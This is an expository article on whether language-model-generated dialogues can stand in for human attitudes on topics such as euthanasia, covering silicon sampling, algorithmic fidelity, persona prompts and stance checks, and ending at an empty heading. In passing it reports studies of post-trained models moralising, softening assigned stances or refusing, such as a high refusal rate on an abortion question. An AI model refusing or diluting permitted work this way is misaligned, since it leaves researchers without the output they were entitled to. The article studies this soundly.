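# Model-generated dialogues as stand-ins for human attitudes on contested topics

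## What generated dialogues are asked to stand in for

A generated dialogue is a conversation written wholly or partly by a language model, in which at least one speaker is not a real person. Researchers, companies and political campaigns produce these dialogues on disputed topics such as abortion, immigration and euthanasia to simulate public debate, to study what a model represents internally, and to train other models. Often the dialogue stands in for something that real people would otherwise have had to say. Whether it can do so depends on how closely it resembles what people think and say, and on which aspect of this the user wants to know about.

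Suppose a researcher wants to learn how people think about euthanasia and prompts a model to write a conversation between a supporter and an opponent. The supporter will probably speak of pain and a patient's right to choose, and the opponent of a doctor's duty to preserve life. Giving each side one speaker does not reflect how the American public divides. Yi's 2024 Gallup report, *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia*, found that 71% of Americans would let doctors painlessly end an incurable patient's life if the patient and family ask for it, including 79% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Opinion on the morality of doctor-assisted suicide was closer, with 53% calling it acceptable and 40% wrong. Church attendance divided people on this moral question far more than party did on legality, with 67% of those who seldom or never attend services finding it acceptable, against 29% of those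 who go weekly. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey that offered a third answer, 34% called a doctor-assisted death morally acceptable, 35% called it wrong, and 29%, a group with no speaker in the dialogue, said it was not a moral issue.

The dialogue can still be useful to a researcher who only wants to know what opponents say and doesn't care about proportions. But using it to show what opponents say involves a different claim about people, which needs different evidence.

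### How a language model writes in character

A language model is a conditional probability distribution over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, x₁ to xₙ₋₁, it assigns a probability p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) to every token that might come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the passage is done. Prompts work because changing the earlier text changes these probabilities. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that most work on simulated survey respondents builds on, gives an example: "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat".

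Developers first train a base model only to predict what comes next in an enormous body of books, news, web forums and other text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next post in a forum thread well requires some model of the people posting, including their goals, temperament and way of writing. They use "persona" for the characters that a model learns to write in this way. Social scientists use the word for a prompt's description of the person the model should speak as (age, party, life story and so on).

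*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the simulator (the base model together with the sampling procedure and the user interface) from the simulacra, the characters it produces. In the euthanasia dialogue, the supporter and the opponent are two simulacra of one simulator. Their lines all come from a single distribution, each conditioned on all the lines before it, whereas two people arguing have separate memories and cannot see each other's thoughts.

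To get a dialogue from a base model, a researcher writes the start of a document, such as a heading, two short descriptions and a first remark, and the model continues it. With a chatbot, the researcher simply asks for the dialogue. The difference comes from post-training, which turns a base model into a helpful and cautious assistant. Developers train the model on requests paired with good replies, some of which are refusals, and train it towards the replies that people rate more highly. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can produce, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, a chatbot that writes an opponent of euthanasia is producing an Assistant who plays an opponent. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call this second-order simulation and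 suspect that it narrows the range of outputs. They concede that post-training may instead reduce variety across the board, without a persona being involved.

Post-training changes how a model handles an assigned stance, meaning one the prompt tells it to express. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) tested six open base models and their post-trained versions on the same 450 unfinished statements. In each, a first-person speaker with some trait (a religion, a party, a sexuality, even a favourite colour) likes, dislikes or feels neutral about a group, and the model has to supply the speaker's opinion. About 1% of the base models' completions moralised about the view in the prompt, compared with about 40% of the post-trained models' completions. Adding an instruction not to editorialise reduced the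 commentary, but the content still differed. A third of the prompts called for dislike, and about a third of base-model completions contained something negative about the group, compared with only about 9% of post-trained completions. Sometimes the model returns nothing usable, as in a case reproduced in *InspireDebate* (2025), where LLaMA-8B, a small model from Meta, refused to argue that society should abandon marriage.

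These are small and mid-sized models of an earlier generation, and the rates will differ in newer ones. Post-training can make a simulated opponent of euthanasia milder than real opponents, which is much harder to notice than a refusal because the dialogue still looks complete.

### Attitudes, stated opinions and assigned stances

An attitude is a fairly lasting leaning for or against something that a person has whether or not anyone asks about it. A stated opinion is what the person says on one occasion in reply to particular words. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) places the whole study of public opinion uneasily between the two, because the term covers both the beliefs members of a community hold and the responses researchers elicit with imperfect, context-sensitive instruments.

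Support for euthanasia in polls depends on the question. In *Americans' Views on Euthanasia and Doctor-Assisted Suicide*, one Gallup question asks whether the law should let doctors "end the patient's life by some painless means", and another asks whether it should let them "assist the patient to commit suicide". Gallup had noted in an earlier report that support drops when the question mentions suicide. Yi found the same in 2024, with 66% in favour when the question mentioned suicide and 71% when it did not, and attributed the gap to stigma. That is plausible, but the two questions also differ in who carries out the act, and only the suicide question specifies severe pain. A person with settled attitudes could therefore answer yes to one and no to the other.

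A stance assigned in a generated dialogue is like a side assigned in a school debate. A pupil told to argue against the motion may do so very well and still reject that position entirely. Her listeners learn what can be said against the motion, and perhaps how good a debater she is, but nothing about her attitude.

Researchers can also leave the stance open and ask the model for its own. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models neutral questions on 107 contested American issues, with and without human-written arguments in the prompt. Without arguments, at least 95% of the answers fell on one side in 222 of 575 pairings of a model with an issue. Adding arguments moved the answers on many issues and could also change whether a model answered at all. With no arguments in the prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused 37.8% of the time when asked whether abortion should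 be legal, and its refusal rate fell sharply when the prompt contained any arguments, including balanced ones. A model's unassigned stance therefore behaves like a very context-sensitive stated opinion, and since it is the output of one system, there is no obvious reason to treat it as representative of a population's attitudes.

### Four claims about people

A researcher who has a generated dialogue in hand might draw any of four conclusions from it:

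1. how many people hold a view;
2. what the people who hold it say in its favour;
3. how they respond to someone who disagrees;
4. what one particular person thinks.

Generated dialogues may be used to estimate four different quantities, which can be written using S for a stance, A for an argument and R for a reply. P(S) is the share of the population that holds the stance. P(A | S) is the distribution of arguments that people who hold the stance give for it. P(R | S, the other speaker's words) is the distribution of their replies to another speaker. P(S | everything known about a person) is the probability that that person holds the stance.

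When a prompt assigns the speakers' stances, the researcher has set S by hand. This is fine for studying arguments or replies, which take the stance as given and can be compared with those of real supporters and opponents. But the dialogue can't then be used to estimate how many people hold a view. Suppose a researcher is unsure whether 70% or 30% of the public supports euthanasia. By Bayes' rule, the dialogue changes the odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio P(dialogue has a supporter and an opponent | 70%) / P(dialogue has a supporter and an opponent | 30%). The prompt required one of each, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same, no matter how many dialogues the researcher generates from that prompt.

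A model's repeated failure to write a strong opponent does not show that opposition is rare among people. In the experiment by Lyman and colleagues, negative views were missing mainly from the output of post-trained models, so their scarcity reflected what developers had trained for. A base model might fail to express a stance because few texts combine it with the persona. That failure would reflect the texts, but the share of texts that express a view is not the same as the share of people who hold it.

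To get evidence about how many people hold each view, researchers need to give the model a persona and leave the stance open. The model then produces the stance itself and can get it wrong. But how open the stance is depends on the persona. If the persona includes a party and an ideology, and the question is how the person votes, the researcher has nearly assigned the answer.

Lyman and colleagues draw a related distinction between using a model to voice a particular viewpoint and using it to reproduce a distribution of attitudes. They hold that a researcher can begin testing a model for the first use without human data, but needs a human sample for the second. Starting without human data seems right when the model plays a part in an experiment and only has to stay in role. The argument does not extend to reporting what people who hold a view say. If a researcher concludes from generated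 text that opponents of euthanasia argue chiefly from the interests of disabled patients, that is a claim about real people, and only their own words can confirm it.

### Algorithmic fidelity

The idea that a model could stand in for survey respondents got its standard form from Argyle and colleagues, whose paper the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They started from a familiar complaint, that language models reproduce the biases of their training text, and turned it round. If a model contains many different biases, each tied to the kind of person who tends to have it, then a suitable prompt might bring out the outlook of any chosen group. They named the property algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. They set four criteria for it, as a minimum:

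1. People cannot tell the generated responses from parallel human ones (the "Social Science Turing Test").
2. The responses fit the background in the prompt well enough for a reader to infer that background from them ("backward continuity").
3. The responses follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
4. The responses show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data ("pattern correspondence").

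They gave no numerical thresholds and asked for repeated support across measures, data sources and groups.

Their method, silicon sampling, addresses the problem that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any population. If V is a vote and B is a person's background, a model implicitly combines the two as P(V, B) = P(V | B) P(B), and its P(B) follows the internet. The researchers therefore took backgrounds from real respondents to representative surveys, turned each into a first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"), and relied on the model only for P(V | B). The resulting set of generated answers, one for each persona, is a silicon sample. The model was the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which had little post-training. The results below show what made the idea credible, but they provide little evidence about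 a chatbot of 2026.

In the first study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as people had done in an earlier survey. The researchers hired 2,873 evaluators, who judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to be human. Four words, however, give an evaluator little evidence of whether a person wrote them. The evaluators guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of the generated ones, where chance would give 33%. The generated lists therefore indicated party, but less reliably than the human lists did.

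The second study compared the presidential votes GPT-3 predicted with those that respondents reported to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The researchers gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each respondent, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, and recorded the probability it gave each candidate's name as the next word.

| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican vote, survey | Agreement, all | Agreement, strong partisans | Agreement, independents |
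|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

The 2020 figures are notable because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, but the last two columns matter more. Where the backstory stated a strong party loyalty, the model nearly always named the right candidate, which anyone could have done from the backstory. For independents it did little better than chance, and in 2020 the correlation between generated and reported votes in this group was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues reply, correctly, that independents are hard to predict. They also removed items from the backstory to see which ones the predictions depended on. Party contributed more than ideology, but neither accounted for everything, and the remaining items still helped when combined. The headline agreement therefore partly reflects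 how much of the answer the researchers had put into the prompt.

The third study went further in that direction. GPT-3 received a mock interview with a respondent's answers to eleven questions and generated the answer to a twelfth, with each question left out in turn. The researchers then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the human and generated data. The mean difference was 0.026. Pairs that were weakly associated among people were also weakly associated in the output, which is better evidence for pattern correspondence than a matching total would be.

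Argyle and colleagues said they were not claiming that the model could simulate a specific individual, and they wanted researchers to establish fidelity afresh for each model and subject. Their evidence came from votes, survey answers and four-word descriptions, and none of their studies involved two speakers who disagree. Lyman and colleagues, a team that overlaps with theirs, repeated the four-word task on newer open models and found that the models' lists only partly matched the human ones. Post-trained models were more positive and less extreme than people, although they did better than base models on some other measures. Later tests against surveys have also had mixed results. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), a sceptical review, singles out a Pew test from the same year in which model-generated and human samples differed.

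### What the argument assumes

The case for stand-ins rests on three premises, and a result that supports one of them may leave the others untouched.

The training text must first record the attitudes of the people in question. Evidence on this comes from the text itself, from who wrote it and when, and from base models, which stay closest to it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models continue Reddit conversations in more varied ways than their post-trained counterparts, on three measures of diversity. This is consistent with the text recording people's attitudes, but varied text may still be inaccurate, and Reddit's users do not represent the public. Silicon sampling can restore weekly churchgoers to their proper share of the sample, but it cannot correct for any differences between churchgoers who write about euthanasia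 online and those who never do. A model may also have been trained on text from periods when attitudes differed. In Gallup's polls, support for legal euthanasia was 37% in 1947, 53% in 1973 and 71% in 2024.

The persona must then select the right part of that record. To test this, researchers change only the persona in the prompt and check whether the output shifts as much as real groups differ. On economic questions, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that differences between groups were about 70% of their human size in base models and about twice their human size in post-trained ones. A post-trained model may therefore make Republicans and Democrats differ more than they really do. The evidence is less favorable for simulating individuals. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychological experiments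 with 208,021 participants and tested whether facts about a participant, such as age, education and questionnaire scores, helped models predict that participant's responses. The effect was close to zero, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Most of these experiments did not concern political opinion, where a fact such as party membership is more predictive.

Finally, the output has to reproduce the group's pattern of opinions, including disagreements within the group and links between opinions. A correct average is not enough to show this. Recht complains about studies that match the survey figures for a demographic category but find no diversity within it, a fault known as flattening. Post-training seems to make this worse. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models matched human responses less closely than their base versions in almost every comparison. The effects were small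 but grew across generations of the Qwen model family, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Most studies still use post-trained models because they are easy to obtain and they follow instructions.

Dialogues rely more on the third premise than surveys do, because every turn becomes part of the prompt for the next. Triedman and Shmatikov found that arguments in a prompt can shift the stance a model expresses, and in a generated dialogue the other speaker keeps supplying such arguments. If a simulated opponent of euthanasia gives way in the eighth exchange, that may be because of how models respond to nearby text, and a real opponent might have held firm. Researchers can't settle this with a survey and have to put people through the same discussion.

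## How dialogues with set positions are produced and checked

To produce a dialogue for comparison with human discussion, a researcher chooses a proposition, fixes the positions, describes the speakers, generates the turns, and then labels and filters the results. Each step shapes what the speakers say. Most published checks test only whether the speakers followed the prompt.

### Choosing a proposition

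A stance is a side on a stated proposition, so everything later depends on how the researcher words it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, chose theirs with unusual care. They had 820 Americans hold short written debates, either with each other or with OpenAI's GPT-4. They began with 60 questions, mostly from debating sites and practice lists, and kept to questions that anyone could understand, that had ready reasons on both sides and that divided opinion. They left out whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, because arguing about it requires data. Twenty crowdworkers then rated each question for their own agreement, their knowledge and how easy it would be to debate. The researchers measured how one-sided opinion was as

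U = |number who agree − number who disagree|

and dropped the ten questions with the highest U, followed by the twenty that the raters thought hardest to debate.

They also sorted the remaining thirty by strength of opinion, measured as the raters' average distance from the neutral midpoint. Abortion and the death penalty were in the group with the weakest opinions, and school uniforms were in the group with the strongest. There were only twenty raters, and these groupings matched the debaters' own strength of opinion very poorly.

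The procedure suits a debate experiment, but it discards questions on which most people agree or have little to say. Dialogues built on the remaining thirty questions would make the public seem divided on every issue.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) uses the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. Its prompt for writing arguments defines agreement as accepting the proposition exactly as written, including words such as "always" and "only". For example, one proposition states that a company's only social responsibility is to deliver profits to its shareholders. Someone who wants companies to make profits and also treat workers well therefore disagrees with it, though a careless reader might label that person a supporter.

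### Assigning a stance or leaving it to the persona

The simplest way to fix a position is to state it in the prompt:

> The proposition is that the law should let doctors end an incurable patient's life if the patient asks. You are against it. Reply to the last message in two or three sentences, and keep to your side.

Salvi and colleagues used a template of this kind. They instructed GPT-4 to pretend to be in an online debate and told it that it had been "randomly assigned to impersonate" the PRO or the CON side. GPT-4 then wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion, each one or two sentences long. The prompts for the rebuttal and conclusion included what the participant debating it had just written. In one condition, the prompt also listed the participant's age, gender, race, education, employment and politics. In that condition, participants who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher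 odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent's side than those who debated a human. Without those details, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant.

The people in this experiment also received their sides at random. In the debates between humans, Salvi and colleagues found that a debater's prior agreement with the assigned side had no significant effect on how far the opponent's opinion shifted.

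The alternative is to describe a person and leave the stance out:

> You are a 58-year-old hospice nurse in Ohio. You go to Mass every week and usually vote for Democrats. A colleague asks whether the law should let doctors end an incurable patient's life at the patient's request. Answer as you would over lunch.

This persona's party and church attendance suggest opposite views, since most Democrats support legal euthanasia but most weekly churchgoers do not find doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable. If the model makes the nurse an opponent of legal euthanasia, a survey of people with the same party and church attendance could show that it chose the wrong position.

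Elbouanani and colleagues used both methods. To test how readily a model with no assigned stance accepts arguments from different kinds of people, they ran nearly 150,000 five-turn conversations in which generated debaters tried to persuade it. In their persona mode, the debater has a political orientation and takes whichever side follows from it. After statistical adjustment, models accepted left-wing debaters' arguments 36.5 percentage points more often than right-wing debaters' arguments. But because the debater's orientation determines its stance in this mode, the models may simply have agreed with left-wing positions.

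Their argument mode separates the two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three arguments for and three against every proposition from each of five orientations, ranging from radical left to radical right. A left-wing debater might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing one because it extends the power of the state. Each debater received a side and the three arguments that matched its side and orientation, and could not add others. The adjusted gap between left and right shrank to 13.6 points, which suggests that much of the larger gap came from the positions themselves. The remaining gap varied with the training data. It was 13.1 points when the researchers fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia articles, and −1.2 when they used matching articles from Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia.

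Argument mode is better for isolating a cause, but it doesn't reflect how common each combination of ideology and position is. In this mode, radical-right debaters defend progressive positions as often as conservative ones.

### Describing the speakers

A label such as "conservative" can lead the model to write a caricature, and the speaker may also announce the label in its first line. Elbouanani and colleagues instead described each orientation by its priorities. Their profile for the right includes property rights, personal responsibility, family, national continuity and distrust of central planning. They also instructed the speaker not to use a political label for itself.

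They also set how knowledgeable each debater sounds and what style of argument it uses. A debater with low competence writes one or two short, informal sentences and is not allowed to use statistics or technical terms. An expert writes five to seven sentences and must explain at least one relevant thinker, institution, body of research or historical case. The styles of argument are reasoning, appeals to feeling, and chains of rhetorical questions.

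Researchers need such definitions to vary one feature at a time, but they also end up setting how often each feature appears. Elbouanani and colleagues also took 5,376 human debates from an existing archive of Debate.org, a site where pairs of users argued over several rounds, and labelled the messages by the same scheme. Of these messages, 88.9% had reasoning as their style, 2.5% had rhetorical questions, and 3.1% counted as expert. An experiment that varies these features systematically can measure their effects, but its transcripts will contain far more expert messages and rhetorical questions than the site did.

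### One script or two agents

There are two common ways to generate the turns. In the first, the model writes the whole conversation in one call:

> Write a ten-turn conversation about legal euthanasia between Ruth, who opposes it, and Daniel, who supports it. Neither of them changes sides.

In the second, each speaker has a separate prompt, and a program passes the messages back and forth:

> You are Ruth, and you oppose legal euthanasia. All you know about Daniel is what he has written below. Write your next message and nothing else.

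Having one model write the whole dialogue as a script takes less compute than having separate agents talk to each other, and the result usually reads better. Its weakness is that the model knows both speakers' intentions and can set up each line for the next. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) measured the effect using 90 everyday social scenarios, such as haggling over a second-hand chair, in which each character had a private goal. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B produced the conversations both as scripts and as exchanges between separate agents. GPT-4 scored characters in scripts as achieving their goals significantly more often, and human raters found the scripts more natural. The agents were wordy and repeated themselves. In the bargaining scenarios, characters in scripts always reached a deal, whereas agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

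Part of the difference between scripts and conversations between separate agents comes from what the speakers know. To isolate this effect, Zhou and colleagues added a version in which separate agents could read each other's private goals. These agents did about as well as the scripts at finding a mutual friend, a cooperative task, but significantly worse at bargaining, even though they had the same information as the scripts' writer. The scripts' remaining advantage presumably comes from having one writer compose both sides at once.

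None of these scenarios concerned a contested political topic, and current models may be less long-winded, but the methods still differ. A script is a poor choice for a researcher who wants to know how opponents of euthanasia respond to a challenge, because the same writer composed the challenge already knowing what the answer would be. Separate agents avoid this problem, but they are often copies of one model, so both sides have the same training.

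### Labelling and filtering

Nobody can read all of 150,000 conversations, so other models label them. Elbouanani and colleagues had up to four models label each reply from the model under test, excluding any model that had written the reply, and used the majority label. The models labelled the reply's stance, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and whether it challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the debater's argument.

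The stance scale had no neutral point, and the labelling prompt assigns a mixed reply to whichever side the reply's conclusion favours. Someone who thinks euthanasia is a matter for each family, and not for the law or general argument, would have to count as a supporter or an opponent.

Filtering removes faulty output from generated dialogues. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents with assigned personality traits discuss 100 ethical, social and political topics. During development, agents repeated their prompts or announced their assigned personalities. The researchers had to clean the output of the Llama and DeepSeek models in particular, and they also compared utterances to catch repeated arguments. A single bad reply can ruin the rest of a conversation because every later turn builds on it.

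Elbouanani and colleagues also had trouble with repetition, and revised their prompts until it became rare. This is good practice, but their coherence figures come from a tuned system and would overstate how well a first attempt would do. Filtering by stance carries another risk, because if a researcher discards every speaker who wavers, the remaining speakers will hold their positions more firmly than people do.

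### Whether speakers keep to their instructions

Researchers usually check whether a model followed its instructions by having readers infer those instructions from the text alone. In a sample of 100 generated arguments from Elbouanani and colleagues, five annotators correctly identified the intended stance in 96% and the political orientation in 92%. In 100 messages, they identified the style of argument in 90% and the level of competence in 89%. Guessing would give about 50% for stance and 20% for orientation, so the models had followed their instructions well. However, the annotators belonged to the research team, and outsiders less familiar with the five profiles might identify fewer of them.

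The team also read 100 complete conversations and judged 94% of them coherent across all five turns. In these, the speakers responded to each other, the debater kept to the assigned position, and no speaker got stuck in a loop. With the same 6% failure rate across the full set, about 9,000 of the 150,000 conversations would have failed.

Earlier models were worse at expressing a persona's stance when that stance was unusual for the persona's group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) used Pew survey data to build personas from a group and a stance, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Seven models from 2023, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, wrote statements for each persona. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement fitted the stance in the prompt or its opposite. The table shows the average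 percentage that fitted the stance in the prompt.

| Group named in the persona | Stance typical of the group | Stance atypical of the group | Same stances, no group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative | 92.5% | 75.9% | 91.6% |
| Black or white | 89.1% | 81.2% | 89.3% |
| Male or female | 82.8% | 78.1% | 83.8% |

Naming a group that usually holds the stance had almost no effect on the score. Naming one that usually rejects it lowered the score, most of all for politics, where about a quarter of the statements supported the side that the prompt had ruled out. The prompt had stated the stance explicitly, so the stereotype sometimes overrode it. Many people hold views that their group usually rejects. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of another Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other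 side.

This failure seems to have become less common. Elbouanani and colleagues deliberately include unusual pairings in their argument mode, and their prompt tells the model not to switch sides when a pairing looks odd. They checked 100 arguments and found four errors. If half of those arguments had unusual pairings and all four errors were among them, the error rate for unusual pairings would be 8%.

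Identifying a speaker's side reveals little about how strongly they hold it. An opponent of euthanasia who has "some concerns" and one who calls it murder both count as opponents. Lyman and colleagues found that post-trained models expressed far less dislike than their prompts called for. A stance check can miss this kind of softening, whereas outright refusals are easy to count. A researcher who needs strong opponents therefore has to measure strength separately, which is harder. When Elbouanani and colleagues compared their automatic stance labels with human ones, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 91.2 out of 100 for the side alone and 85.2 when the labels also distinguished strong from ordinary positions.

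Simulated speakers can also drift out of character during a dialogue. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) simulated long public meetings of a Washington appeals court, a Virginia school board and a New Zealand district council. Each simulated speaker represented a real participant, with a profile drawn from that person's longest speeches. A classifier trained on the real transcripts predicted who was speaking, and the researchers compared its accuracy in the first and last tenth of each meeting. With prompting alone, accuracy for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B dropped by 14 to 18 percentage points on average, and by about 40 in the court simulations. Accuracy for Llama hardly dropped. Fine-tuning on the transcripts reduced the average drop across models from about 13 points to 8, and some fine-tuned speakers became easier to recognise as the meeting went on.

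Keeping a manner of speaking is different from keeping a position. Merrill and Srivastava also had GPT-5 judge whether speakers later voted in line with what they had said. Speakers simulated by the fine-tuned Qwen model did so in about 58% of cases, and those simulated by Llama in 63% to 74%. These figures are rough, because GPT-5's judgments matched the human majority only 71% of the time. Still, if a researcher is studying decisions, it is a serious fault for a simulated board member to argue for a budget and then vote against it.

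Bhandari and colleagues found that consistency also depends on which models talk to each other. They tested personality traits rather than stances, but the same may hold for opinions. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) gave agents one of five positions between full disagreement and full agreement. The agents drifted towards an opinion that depended on the model and the topic.

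A high score for persona consistency can mean that a model brings up its persona where it doesn't belong. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, studied everyday chat in which the other speaker raised a subject unrelated to the persona. The four models they tested brought the persona up anyway, and did so more as the prompt gave more details about it. On one dataset, a score for inappropriate persona use rose from 0.60 with no persona in the prompt to 0.90 with the full one, while a standard consistency score rose from 0.11 to 0.92. In a debate on euthanasia, the hospice nurse from Ohio could score very well by mentioning her patients, her parish and her party in every reply.

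### Whether the text passes as human

Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity, the first of which is that people cannot tell generated responses from human ones. With longer text, whether people can tell the difference depends heavily on who is judging and what they see.

In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, about three in four participants who had faced GPT-4 correctly said so. Those who had faced a person did no better than chance, with about half thinking their opponent was an AI. Because participants so often mistook people for AIs, the three-in-four figure overstates how well they could spot one. GPT-4 wrote more analytically than people did and used "I" and "you" less, partly because its prompt told it to be brief and not to address the opponent directly.

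Merrill and Srivastava's results were more favorable to the models. Crowdworkers read excerpts of four consecutive utterances from real and simulated meetings, and correctly identified the simulated ones only 44.5% of the time. (This figure comes from the paper's appendix, which says they judged excerpts one at a time. The main text gives 45.5% and says they chose between two excerpts side by side.) They correctly identified simulated excerpts 60% of the time for GPT-OSS, 42% for Qwen and 36% for Llama.

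Merrill and Srivastava conclude that the simulations were largely indistinguishable from real transcripts, but workers who could not tell the two apart should have scored near 50%. If the 36% for Llama is not a chance result, the workers noticed a difference but mistook the simulated speech for the real speech. Public meetings are also full of set phrases, such as roll calls and motions, and four turns give a speaker little chance to say anything a real member would not. Over whole simulated meetings, the classifier attributed only 20% to 33% of the fine-tuned models' utterances to the right speaker, which suggests that the speech was plausible for a meeting but seldom distinctive of the person.

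*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) applied the Turing test to discussions among several users. Human observers compared generated conversations with real ones from Reddit, and the study concludes in its subtitle that language models "can generate realistic multi-user discussions".

Software is much better at detecting generated text. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate particular users by writing one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and generated replies. With ordinary persona prompts, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. It was still right 70% to 80% of the time after the researchers had tried giving the models examples of each user's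 style and retrieved context, fine-tuning them, and selecting among 20 candidate replies. Toxicity was among the most distinguishing features on all three platforms, and emotional language also differed between human and generated replies. Replies from base models were harder to detect than those from post-trained models.

These findings are compatible. A trained classifier can pick up small statistical regularities across thousands of replies, while a crowdworker sees a few lines and relies on a hunch. Pagan and colleagues also tested mostly small models. Human judges are the right test for a study in which participants must believe they are talking to a person, but a classifier is more relevant to a study of how people express themselves, because it can detect differences that readers miss.

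Pagan and colleagues also compared each generated reply with what the real user had written. When they selected replies that were harder to detect as model-generated, those replies were less similar in meaning to the user's. Selecting for similar meaning did not reliably make detection harder. A researcher who tunes a simulated opponent of euthanasia to sound more human may therefore make its replies less like what a real opponent would say.

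### How far to trust stance labels

Many of these checks require a person or model to decide which side a text takes, which is often difficult with real speech. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of small online groups that discussed political reform, climate and the economy in an event with 38 American colleges. Four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on 15 of them (37.5%).

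Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.558. It is calculated as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so the raters disagreed about 44% as much as they would have by labelling at random. The version used here treats a clash between "oppose" and "support" as worse than one between "oppose" and "neutral". Fleiss' kappa, which treats every mismatch alike, was lower at 0.397. The difference suggests that many disagreements were about whether a statement took a side at all.

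Goyal and colleagues then left out each of the four raters in turn and compared both that rater's labels and GPT-4o's with the consensus of the other three. GPT-4o was at least as close to the consensus as the left-out rater in 150 of 160 comparisons. This supports using models to label thousands of statements if the researcher averages the results, but it doesn't show that any single label is reliable. A claim that support rose across 500 conversations is therefore much safer than a claim that one speaker changed sides in the sixth turn.

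The generated arguments of Elbouanani and colleagues were far easier to label, and the intended stance was recovered in 96% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Goyal's raters had a neutral option and all four had to agree, while the prompt for the generated arguments demanded one clear sentence for or against. But the contrast points to a weakness in the check. A generated speaker whose stance is always clear gets a perfect score, even though people in a discussion are hard to read because they tell stories, ask questions and grant points to the other side.

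### Obedient speakers and real ones

Elbouanani and colleagues made a rare comparison by having the same models respond to both generated debaters and arguments from real Debate.org users. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.94 across 26 combinations of orientation and other traits, and the models most often accepted arguments from nearly the same types of people in both. This is good evidence that generated debaters can show which of two groups a model favours.

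By the end of the conversation, the models accepted or amplified the argument of a persona-mode debater in 54.5% of cases, and that of a real user in 21.4%. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest persistence as an explanation. The generated debaters had instructions to keep pressing towards one goal, whereas real users had been writing to another person and would narrow a claim or move to a new point. Persistence can't be the whole explanation, because the models accepted the arguments of left-wing generated debaters 48.2% of the time on the first turn, before any pressing, and those of left-wing real users only 39.0% of the time by the end. The topics also differed, and the generated arguments may have been of a kind the models accept more readily.

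The debaters passed their checks for stance, orientation and style, but did not have the same effect as real users. The study's ethics statement says the profiles are not "claims about the behavior or abilities of real individuals". The checks show that the model followed its instructions, which an experiment on models needs. But the annotators compared the text with the prompt, not with anything said by people who hold the view, so the checks can't show that the speakers resemble those people. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings kept to the assigned stance more often than models trained only on example replies (90.3% against 81.1%), but took a narrower view of each persona, and the variety of their statements fell by as much as 58.2%. A stance check would not detect this loss, because it would pass a thousand simulated opponents of euthanasia even if they all cited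 a doctor's duty to preserve life.

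## Generated arguments compared with arguments people write

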